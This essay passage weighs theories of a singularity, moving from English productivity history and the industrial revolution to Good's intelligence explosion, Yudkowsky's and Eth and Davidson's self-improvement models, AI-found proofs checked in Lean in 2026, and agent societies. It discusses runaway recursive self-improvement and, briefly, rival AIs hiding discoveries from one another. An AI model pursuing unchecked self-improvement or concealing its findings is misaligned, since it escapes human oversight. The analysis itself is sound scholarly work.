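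Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national output to about 40%. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. Such a sudden increase in borrowing would normally raise the interest rate, so lenders had evidently come to trust the government.

This is good evidence that the settlement made the state a better borrower, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, since the immediate reason for the borrowing was a war with France. North and Weingast admit that data on general economic activity are too sparse for a major test of their thesis, and that nobody has the evidence to reconstruct what would have happened if the Stuarts had won.

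A better test is to ask when English productivity began to rise. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate it from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for the period. In the simplest version of their model,

*W* = (1 − *α*) *A* (*Z*/*L*)^*α*

where *W* is the real wage, *A* is productivity, *Z* is the amount of land, which is fixed, and *L* is the number of workers. The parameter *α* measures how strongly crowding on the land pushes wages down. If wages rise because plague has killed many of the workers, *A* has not changed. If wages rise while the population is growing, *A* must have gone up.

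The estimate of *α* comes from the Black Death of 1348, which serves as a natural experiment because it cut the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives *α* = 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by about 62% (2^0.7 ≈ 1.62) without any improvement in technique. England's population fell by half between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. After that, they began to rise together.

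Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity in England did not grow before 1600. In their preferred model, it then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. The starting date is uncertain. The simple model gives a 60% chance that growth began before 1640, shortly before the Civil War, and a 73% chance that it began before 1680. 1600 is also the most likely date in richer versions of the model. Growth did not surge after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the simple model, it was 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810.

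These results make it unlikely that growth began with the settlement of 1688, but North and Weingast had not quite claimed that it did. They wrote that the economy was already expanding and that the constraints on it had to change for development to continue. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the settlement may have helped sustain growth.

Earlier changes in institutions may also have started the rise in productivity. Henry VIII had confiscated and sold the monasteries' land, serfdom had collapsed after the Black Death, and small farmers had gained firmer rights to their land. Merchants in England and Holland were using commercial courts, marine insurance and double-entry bookkeeping. The method cannot separate such changes from better tools, because both appear as a rise in *A*. It also assumes that employers paid workers what their labour added to output. If employers gradually lost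 the power to underpay, the model would count some of the resulting rise in wages as productivity growth, although the authors expect this error to be small.

Economic growth may also have come before the change in institutions. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that Atlantic trade enriched a class of merchants, who then won secure property rights through the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. In their account, growth changed institutions, which then caused more growth. This fits the dates well, and it resembles what Shin and colleagues found for early states, which grew in size before their records improved.

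### How slowly industry began

If growth started around 1600, the factories of the late eighteenth century did not begin it, and for decades they did not speed it up much. In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found two errors in the estimates behind older accounts of a sudden take-off. *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2003) explains that one set of estimates had used an unsuitable price index to remove inflation, and another had given too much weight to cotton, the fastest-growing industry. Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, concluded that industry was nearly twice as large in the mid-eighteenth century as people had thought, and that it then grew about a third more slowly than they had thought.

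Crafts (2019) reports in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* that newer data have lowered the productivity figures further. Productivity here means output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

| Estimate for about 1800–1830 | Output growth per year | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, 1981 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Crafts and Harley, 1992 | 1.9% | 0.35% |
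| Crafts, 2019 | 1.6% | 0.2% |

The cotton and iron industries were changing fast but were too small to have much effect on the whole economy. According to Crafts, steam power added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. Productivity growth did not pass 1% a year until after 1856.

Some historians dispute the low growth estimates. Peter Temin pointed out that Britain went on exporting most kinds of manufactured goods, which would be surprising if only a few industries had improved. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued that national totals miss much of what was revolutionary, including new ways of organising work and the employment of women and children. But Antràs and Voth also found slow growth when they recalculated productivity from wages, rents and the cost of capital, which are largely independent of the output figures. In Crafts and Harley's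 view, the revolutionary part was the movement of labour from agriculture into industry. This change in how society organised itself came before any dramatic change in the growth rate.

### Growth without better brains

The industrial revolution separates the effect of individual brainpower from other causes better than any earlier case. British workers between 1760 and 1830 had the same brains as their grandparents and hardly any more education. The index of labour quality that Crafts uses, based on years of schooling, changed by no more than 0.02% a year in either direction. Steam engines replaced muscle rather than thought, and electronic computers were more than a century away. Someone who defined a singularity by the processing power of individual brains or machines would not have foreseen the industrial revolution.

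Energy is a more serious rival explanation than intelligence. Before steam, people got most of their power from crops, animals and wood, all of which needed land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that before industrialisation a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54%, and that by 1860 this had fallen to 0.29%. Allowing for that change lowers their estimate of productivity growth between 1800 and 1870 from 16% a decade to 5%. Much of the apparent leap in ingenuity was therefore due to coal easing a shortage of land, which neither definition of the singularity takes into account.

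Markets may still have contributed to the change to coal. Robert Allen argues that inventors developed spinning machines and steam engines in Britain because wages there were high and coal was cheap, which made labour-saving machines profitable. Inventors did not need to know why labour was expensive, just as the tin users in Hayek's example did not need to know why tin had become scarce.

If markets calculate, the amount of calculation in society rose enormously during the nineteenth century, and it took place between people rather than in their heads. Shalizi's argument would then be about computing power, though not the power of any brain or machine, which makes it awkward to cite against Kurzweil.

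### The five questions

1. *New carrier or code?* Mostly no. Prices, ledgers and print were all old by 1750. The telegraph was a new channel, but it carried messages in existing languages.
2. *New institutions?* Yes. The Bank of England, the industrial research laboratory and the modern corporation all belong to this period. Growth probably began before any of them, so they are better candidates for having sustained it than for having started it.
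3. *A jump in pace?* Yes, if the comparison spans centuries. English productivity growth went from zero before 1600 to 2% a decade and then 5%, and DeLong puts the growth of the world's technology at 2% a year after 1870. From one decade to the next, people would have had trouble noticing.
4. *Unforeseeable?* Yes, and here there were people making forecasts. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would always hold wages down. That was a fair reading of the previous five centuries, and even of the previous 70 years, when productivity had risen and wages had slipped. The importance of land was already falling as he wrote, and within a few generations his rule no longer described England.
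5. *More processing power in the single unit?* No, and this is the clearest no of the four past cases. But the first answer is also close to a no, so industry supports only the half of the organisational definition that concerns coordination.

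## The intelligence explosion: machines that improve machines

Writing and industry changed what people could do without changing their brains, whereas I. J. Good's 1965 argument concerns designers that can also improve themselves. Good thought that once a machine surpassed people at designing machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Either faster chips or a better way of learning on the same chips might make each new machine cleverer.

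Good's word "unquestionably" is doubtful. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor manages a gain of only 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, as Good said, but capability levels off about 21% above its starting point. If every generation instead gains 10%, capability rises 117-fold in 50 generations. This kind of steady growth assumes what the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats whether this holds as the open problem in Good's argument and does not claim to have solved it.

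### Doubling times that halve

Yudkowsky had given a version with dates in 1996. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls it the most compelling argument for a singularity and traces the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. For decades, computing speed had doubled about every two years, with people doing the research. Suppose that AI researchers as able as people take over, and that they run on the computers they are improving. Their first two years of work double the speed of computers, and therefore their own. They get through the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months and the next in three. The intervals add up to

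2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The tenth doubling comes about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and the sum does not cover anything after that year.

The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one takes twice as much work as the last, the growing difficulty exactly cancels the growing speed, and doublings keep arriving every two years. If each takes three times as much, the intervals lengthen to three years, then four and a half. A single equation covers all these cases:

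d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*p*

Here *I* is capability, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* measures how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before it. Starting from *I* = 1, three values of *p* give three kinds of growth:

| *p* | Solution | Doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | *I* = (1 + *kt*/2)² | Each is 1.41 times the last |
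| 1 | *I* = e^(*kt*) | All equal |
| 2 | *I* = 1/(1 − *kt*) | Each is half the last |

Yudkowsky's researchers correspond to *p* = 2. Capability counts once because each year of work improves the computers by a constant percentage, and again because faster researchers fit more work into a calendar year. To solve this case, divide both sides by *I*² and integrate, which gives 1 − 1/*I* = *kt*. With *k* = ¼ per year, *I* is 2 after two years, 4 after three, 8 after three and a half, and infinite after four. (These researchers get faster computers only when a doubling is complete. If every small gain took effect at once, infinity would come after 2.9 years.)

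This is hyperbolic growth, which occurs whenever *p* is above 1 and reaches infinity at a fixed date. That date is 1/((*p* − 1)*k*) years away, so with *k* still at ¼ and *p* at 1.1, it is 40 years away. A *p* above 1 could therefore mean either an upheaval within a few years or a long acceleration that people could get used to.

Hutter accepts that the laws of physics probably rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, where some quantity becomes infinite. But present computers are so far from the physical limits that growth could continue for a very long way. Hutter thinks human reluctance is the most likely thing to prevent this growth, though he doesn't consider it very likely to do so.

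Hutter also distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If everything in a simulated society ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice no change and be no cleverer. The 1996 argument is about speed, the quantity Kurzweil plotted. Good's conclusion follows only if the faster researchers also discover better ways of thinking.

### Returns on reinvested cognition

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky drops the assumption of steady doubling and asks how much an AI gains when it uses its abilities to improve those same abilities. He illustrates the question with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reactor's multiplication factor was 1.0006, so each neutron led on average to slightly more than one in the next round,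 and neutron levels doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without them the factor would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had reached a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

So the speed of a chain reaction depends on both how large the returns are and how soon they can be reinvested. Yudkowsky insists that he is not arguing by analogy, because uranium does not think. But the comparison is useful for sorting the possibilities, and the paper describes three.

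In the "intelligence fizzle", returns on self-improvement diminish quickly. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. If an AI's gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work it puts in, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 3 units. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the gain only to about 3.001. Human-level AI might then exist but not be worth its running costs.

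In the "intelligence combustion", AI joins an economy that already reinvests its gains in knowledge and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. No single AI contributes more than a small share of the research, so growth speeds up but leaves people some time to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson.

An intelligence explosion requires improvements in intelligence to bring large returns with short delays. Yudkowsky offers two pieces of evidence that the returns could be large. First, evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to produce. Second, people made all their gains from farming, science and computers without enlarging their brains or speeding up their neurons, whereas an AI could use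 its gains to make the equivalent of both changes to itself.

The point about evolution comes with a footnote calling it "incredibly oversimplified", and the evolution of brains is also hard to separate from culture. If Dor is right that people who were good at pointing and learning did better in groups that relied on those skills, a new form of coordination was helping to produce the brains. The second point is better. Supporters of the organisational definition can cite the industrial revolution to show that a society can be transformed without better brains, but Yudkowsky takes the same fact to mean that we have never seen what happens when brains improve too. Both readings are fair, so the industrial figures cannot establish what *p* would be for machines.

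### Could software run away by itself?

Chip factories take years to build, so an intelligence explosion that depends on more chips would face a long delay. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether one could happen with a fixed supply of chips if AI systems did all the research on AI software. The outcome then depends largely on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

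Some algebra connects this to the earlier equation. Let *S* be the efficiency of the software and *R* the cumulative research effort, so that *S* = *R*^*r*. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to *S*. Combining the two gives growth in *S* with

*p* = 2 − 1/*r*

If *r* = 1, growth is exponential. If *r* = 2, then *p* = 1.5 and, in theory, software reaches infinity in finite time. If *r* = ½, then *p* = 0 and software improves linearly, however many AI researchers it runs. Whether software could run away depends on whether *r* exceeds 1 and stays there as the easier discoveries run out.

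Eth and Davidson judged a runaway plausible, but any estimate of *r* must rely on data from past research, which people did with a growing supply of chips. This is a serious problem for the forecast because experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for them. Training a new model also takes time, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another unless the researchers find faster ways to train. Better software could ease either constraint, but nobody knows by how much.

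### Replicators, brains and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky also describes a history of earlier breaks, which includes two of the same events as the organisational account. Before life, a star that burned for longer did not pass that quality on to other stars, so new stars were no more likely to have it. With the first replicator, the search for good designs began to build on its own results. For Yudkowsky, natural selection mattered because it was a new way of searching, and the amount of matter that living things absorbed was incidental.

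*Surprised by Brains*, a post from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, treats brains with language as the second such process. In the post, two characters argue over what early humans might do, having never seen an intelligence before. The Believer predicts that brains building on one another's efforts will design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic reasonably but wrongly rejects this, because animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years and never done anything of the kind, and hominids have merely learned to "send low-bandwidth signals over their vocal cords".

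A supporter of the organisational view could have written much of this. The Believer expects ideas, rather than brains, to accumulate improvements, and is waiting for humans to invent a way of storing information with lasting digital accuracy, "their equivalent of DNA". In both accounts, language let knowledge build up, but they differ on what would count as the next event of the same kind. On the organisational view, it would be another carrier of knowledge and another way to coordinate. For Yudkowsky, it is a designer that can rewrite itself, which neither natural selection nor any human being could do.

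When a reader asked whether the dialogue was more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was only a surface analogy: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." The dialogue shows that an observer who extrapolates from the past may miss a break in the trend, but not that another break is likely.

The Skeptic had argued that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas. In fact, humans left them behind. In his reply, Hanson suggested that this happened because genes do not pass between species, so chimpanzees could not acquire the useful brain changes that arose in early humans. Among people, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited how far the first to have an innovation can pull ahead. Anyone who expects a single AI to leave the world behind has to explain what would stop its discoveries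 from spreading.

Yudkowsky answered that some improvements cannot spread to humans. Hanson had treated inventions such as Douglas Engelbart's computer mouse as comparable to a bigger prefrontal cortex. People can pick up a mouse and use it, but they cannot adopt a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons that way. Humans would then compare to a self-improving AI much as chimpanzees compare to humans. Hanson was not satisfied, and asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs, and why an unfriendly AI would not use them to trade instead of to fight.

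Each seems right about a different barrier. A person cannot install a better learning algorithm, so Yudkowsky's point about humans holds. But a trained model is a file that other machines can copy and run, so improvements could pass between AIs more easily than they ever passed between people. Later readers of the post suggested that improvements might still not spread, because rival AIs could agree on the best design for a successor but disagree about its goals, which would give each a motive to hide what it had found. Although the argument started from intelligence, whether improvements spread would then depend on secrecy, ownership and trust, which are institutional matters.

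### Mathematics in 2026 as a test of ability

Mathematics allows a more recent comparison, because a theorem is either proved or not and AI reached the research frontier there within about a year. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the first reactions, including *Quanta Magazine*'s account of an expert guiding the model through months of repeated work. One number theorist thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

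Human guidance played a smaller part in October, when OpenAI released 722 papers at once. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to *Quanta*, which Torres cites. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls the release a watershed and quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, all of whose publicly stated open problems were on the list. But Calegari also reports that the papers are "atrociously written", that a few are wrong, and that they made little progress on the central problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures that link number theory to other fields. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, estimate that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician.

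These facts show a gain in ability that no change in how mathematicians organise themselves could explain. A model that settles a long-open question from one prompt has done something that thousands of people with the same literature had not. The literature is the accumulated product of a culture, as proponents of the organisational view can point out, but everyone working on these problems had access to that culture.

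The evidence addresses only part of Good's argument. The results make it easier to believe that machines can exceed people at a hard intellectual activity, but they don't measure the return when that activity is AI research. Proving a theorem about prime numbers does not make Claude better at designing its successor. *p* could be below 1 for AI research even if models proved everything on Duminil-Copin's list.

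### A language that a machine can check

Alpöge's proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply, but Lean accepts no gaps, so a computer can check the proof.

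A machine-checked proof can still go wrong, most simply by proving the wrong thing. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A natural-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard set out four tests for proofs that AI has written. Eight days later Alpöge released the proof, and the next day volunteers had applied all four, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes:

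1. *Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?* Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on the project that wrote it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same file.
3. *Does it prove that exact statement?* Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
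4. *Is every step valid?* Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs of their own that, assuming set theory is sound, they cannot accept a false one.

People can now use a formal proof to verify the software that checks formal proofs. This is the closest thing in modern mathematics to the recursive closure that Prokopenko and colleagues require of a code, but the match is only partial because programmers still write and maintain that software.

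Calegari offers the classification of finite simple groups as a precedent for comparison. Its leader, Daniel Gorenstein, announced the result in 1983, and mathematicians took another two decades to close a gap in it. Referees working by hand could not have got through 250,000 pages. Claude was capable enough to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians could accept it within a day because of the formal language and the people who maintain that language.

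Lean was introduced in 2013, before these results, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). AI removed the labour that had kept most mathematicians from using it. In September 2026 an Anthropic model wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Buzzard had been working on the same task by a different route, as he recounts in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The argument dates from the 1990s, so the model's achievement was to translate it. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model check a paper in the same way. A language once used by specialists is becoming an everyday tool, much as writing did when schools began to teach it.

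Some of the new formal work is less reliable than it looks. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main result. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, but its statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. According to Torres's summary of their work, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow did not match the written argument.

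Mathematicians also now know from a checked proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they mostly cannot explain why. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are and puts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis last. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses where the Lean version has full proofs. The proof may become easier to understand, since a version of 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth of the original length, appeared five days after the first release, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too.

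Dong, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics*, argue that the difficulty extends beyond one proof. Mathematicians have nearly always recorded their work as linear text, and modern proofs have grown too large and complex for that format to serve readers well. If they are right, formal code has solved the problem of checking proofs, but mathematicians still lack a good format for explaining them.

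### The arXiv cap and the strain on institutions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the repository where scientists post papers before journals review them, limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and that AI has put that limit in doubt. Monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They almost doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026, when staff and moderators also received nearly 9,000 support tickets.

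The cap on submissions is an institutional change, but a defensive one. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much the moderators can handle rather than on how much science people are doing. The rule may also be easy to evade, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blog telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. The submission figures also don't measure ability, since the tools that help prove theorems also help people write unnecessary papers.

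Most of the larger changes are still proposals. Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to give up their "ownership culture", in which careers depend on who proved what first, and to hire people for their talks, discussion and mentoring. Calegari wants departments to reward those who make sense of machine-made results. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) ask for a coordinated effort to put the whole subject into Lean and fear that a hurried one would do lasting damage. Hexagon, a new repository for mathematics, is running in a trial version, and a human moderator looks at every deposit.

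One episode suggests how mathematical refereeing might change. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the proof, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Nobody had appointed them as referees or planned the review.

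The order of events favours Good's side of the dispute. Apart from Lean, which already existed when the models became able to use it, ability rose first and institutions have been catching up. Shin and colleagues found something similar in early states, where growth in size came before record-keeping. But the most important proof relied on a language and a community of volunteers that people had built over more than a decade. Without them, it would have been very hard to tell a quarter of a million machine-written pages from nonsense.

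### The five questions

1. *New carrier or code?* Good's argument does not need one. In practice a trained model is a new carrier, because other machines can copy what it has learned exactly, and Lean has a good claim to be a new code for proofs. Neither is what makes the explosion happen in the theory.
2. *New institutions?* Also not needed, though Yudkowsky's account allows for them. He writes of smarter "agencies" instead of agents so as to include well-coordinated groups. (The case for a society of many AIs belongs with AI agents.) In mathematics, the institutional changes so far are mostly stopgaps and proposals.
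3. *A jump in pace?* The theory predicts one in capability if *p* is above 1, and nobody has measured *p* for AI research. arXiv submissions now double in about two years instead of nearly eight, which is a jump in the number of papers.
4. *Unforeseeable?* In part. Good foresaw the event itself in 1965, and the equation even gives a date to anyone who supplies the numbers. What would follow is another matter. Hutter suggests that people watching from outside might eventually be unable to tell an accelerated society of machines from noise.
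5. *More processing power in the single unit?* Yes in Yudkowsky's version of 1996, where speed is all that grows. In the scenario that Eth and Davidson examined, the chips stay the same and only the software improves, so machines could become far more intelligent with no new hardware at all. A forecaster who tracked only the price of computation, as Kurzweil did, could miss that kind of explosion completely.

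## AI agents as the next transition in language and institutions

In mathematics, machines became more capable first, and institutions are now trying to keep up. But two articles from 2026 describe the AI transition mainly as a change in organisation. One treats AI as a new way of passing on human skill. The other predicts that the next leap in intelligence will come from societies of people and AI agents.

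### Copying know-how

The argument about skill comes from Xiao-Liang Qi, a physicist at Stanford. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* ranks AI third after life and language, partly because complex information processing no longer happens only in brains. Qi thinks it matters more that some skills that are hard to write down can now be copied. People have long used books and papers to share what they can put into words, but much of what an expert knows is harder to write down, such as how to tell whether an odd result is an error or a discovery. A student learns this by working beside an expert. Papers also leave out most failed attempts and practical tricks, so each newcomer has to rediscover them. A model trained on enough records of people solving problems can reproduce some of this know-how, and anyone with the file can copy the model.

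Qi expects this to change scientific publishing. Researchers would publish a paper along with an AI agent that had taken part in the work. A reader could ask the agent why it had used a certain approximation, or tell it to rerun the analysis under a different assumption. Agents from two projects could compare their results and suggest a third project to the human authors. Qi adds that science would still need a fixed record, because people need a stable text to cite and check.

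This is a better argument for the organisational definition than the one about processors. A skill that exists only in people disappears unless they train successors, whereas copying a model that has learned the skill preserves it, much as DNA preserves a useful gene. However, Qi doesn't measure how much unwritten skill models have absorbed, and tricks that experts never recorded are not in the training text. Qi's answer is only a prediction that agents will learn these tricks by doing routine research themselves, with access to the instruments and the failed trials, though it may well prove right.

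### A society instead of a single mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that each earlier intelligence explosion created "a new, socially aggregated unit of cognition" without upgrading individual brains. They use the term more broadly than Good did, and reject the idea of a singularity as one enormous mind that keeps improving itself. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language started the cultural ratchet, and writing, law and bureaucracy then moved social intelligence into institutions that could plan further ahead than any member. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy as a whole, and in their view the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe.

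The article predicts that the next unit will consist of people and AI agents in constantly changing combinations. One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy part of the task and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck can do the same. The article also predicts that eight billion people will interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions.

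This argument oversimplifies the history. It works well for writing and industry, since neither needed better brains. Primates are a poor fit because the theory that Evans and colleagues cite for them, the social brain hypothesis, links larger groups to larger brains. Language is somewhere in between, because most of the growth in brain size came before it, but the brain's wiring may have changed as language emerged.

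The article also proposes a new approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like those they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They recommend "institutional alignment", which relies on roles and rules. A court can function with any competent judge, lawyers and jury because everyone knows what each role requires. Agents would likewise have to follow the protocol for their role, and it would matter less which agent filled it.

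Some of these roles would involve checking other AI systems. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine the executive branch's risk assessments. The idea comes from the separation of powers in the American Constitution.

Roles restrain people partly because anyone who abuses a role can lose their job or go to prison. The article does not explain what would deter an agent that its owner can delete and replace with a copy. Roles also work only if their occupants are willing and able to follow the rules, so institutional alignment would probably supplement the training of individual models rather than replace it.

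### Models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which James Evans co-wrote a year earlier, draws a different conclusion from similar ideas. It calls the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and compares the models to print, markets and bureaucracies. Prices and government statistics leave out detail but help people coordinate, and a large model does the same with text and pictures. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot to write a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

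This would make AI important in the way that print was. The article points out that societies responded to print with editors, peer review and libel law, and to markets with deposit insurance and financial regulators. All of these took sustained effort. *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), a post on Benzon's blog, quotes Henry Farrell as saying that this perspective "pushes Singularity thinking to one side". In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi describe AI as another stage in a long industrial revolution. Shalizi believes the industrial revolution was the singularity, so AI would be a continuation of it rather than a new one.

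The contrast between a cultural technology and an agent was easier to draw in March 2025 than it is now. Farrell and colleagues accepted that a machine might one day form and test its own beliefs about the world, but wrote that existing systems were very far from doing so and that making models larger would not change what they were. Since then, developers have also trained models to use tools and work through long tasks, and the mathematics results of 2026 go beyond reorganising what people had already written. A model can still be a cultural technology, because it passes on what people know, while also acting as an agent.

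The two articles Evans co-wrote therefore lead to different forecasts. The 2025 article describes people using a new tool to coordinate with one another. In the 2026 article, most of the minds that coordinate are not human, which would be a much larger break with the past.

### Arguments inside one model

Evans and colleagues rely heavily on an experiment that two of them helped conduct. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models for comparison. They then used another AI model to check the working for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and open disagreement.

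The comparison controlled for the problem and the length of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning broke off to point out that the molecule was different from the one it had assumed, while the ordinary model went on to a wrong answer without any such correction.

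To test whether this style improves reasoning, the researchers strengthened or suppressed an internal feature of a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. The feature is active when people in a conversation express surprise, for instance with "Oh!". The model then attempted 1,024 puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1% of the puzzles normally, 54.8% with the feature strengthened, and 23.8% with it suppressed.

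This shows that the feature matters, but it doesn't show that conversation is the reason. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature led to accuracy only about 4 percentage points higher than strengthening a random feature unrelated to conversation. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle. A person who says "Oh!" and rechecks a sum is more likely to get it right, even without imagining a conversation. A statistical analysis attributed the smaller part of the gain to checking and similar strategies, and the measured strategies did not explain the rest.

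The training experiments are more persuasive. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for correct answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy on the puzzles rose from almost zero to about 58% in 250 steps, and it began to question and contradict itself more often although nothing rewarded it for doing so. The researchers also prepared some copies with dialogues between several characters and others with monologues, using the same problems and correct answers for both:

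| Model | Training step | Prepared with dialogues | Prepared with monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

Something about the dialogue format evidently helped. But a copy of Qwen that had received neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the copy trained on dialogues. The models were also small, and the tasks were simple.

Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" reasoning models' advantage on hard problems, but these experiments don't establish that much. Kim and colleagues explicitly decline to say whether the text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imagining such a discussion. In transcripts of human debates, their AI judge usually matched words to the right speaker, with an accuracy of 82% for two speakers and 69% for four. This shows that the judge can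 separate speakers who exist, but not that a model's reasoning contains separate speakers.

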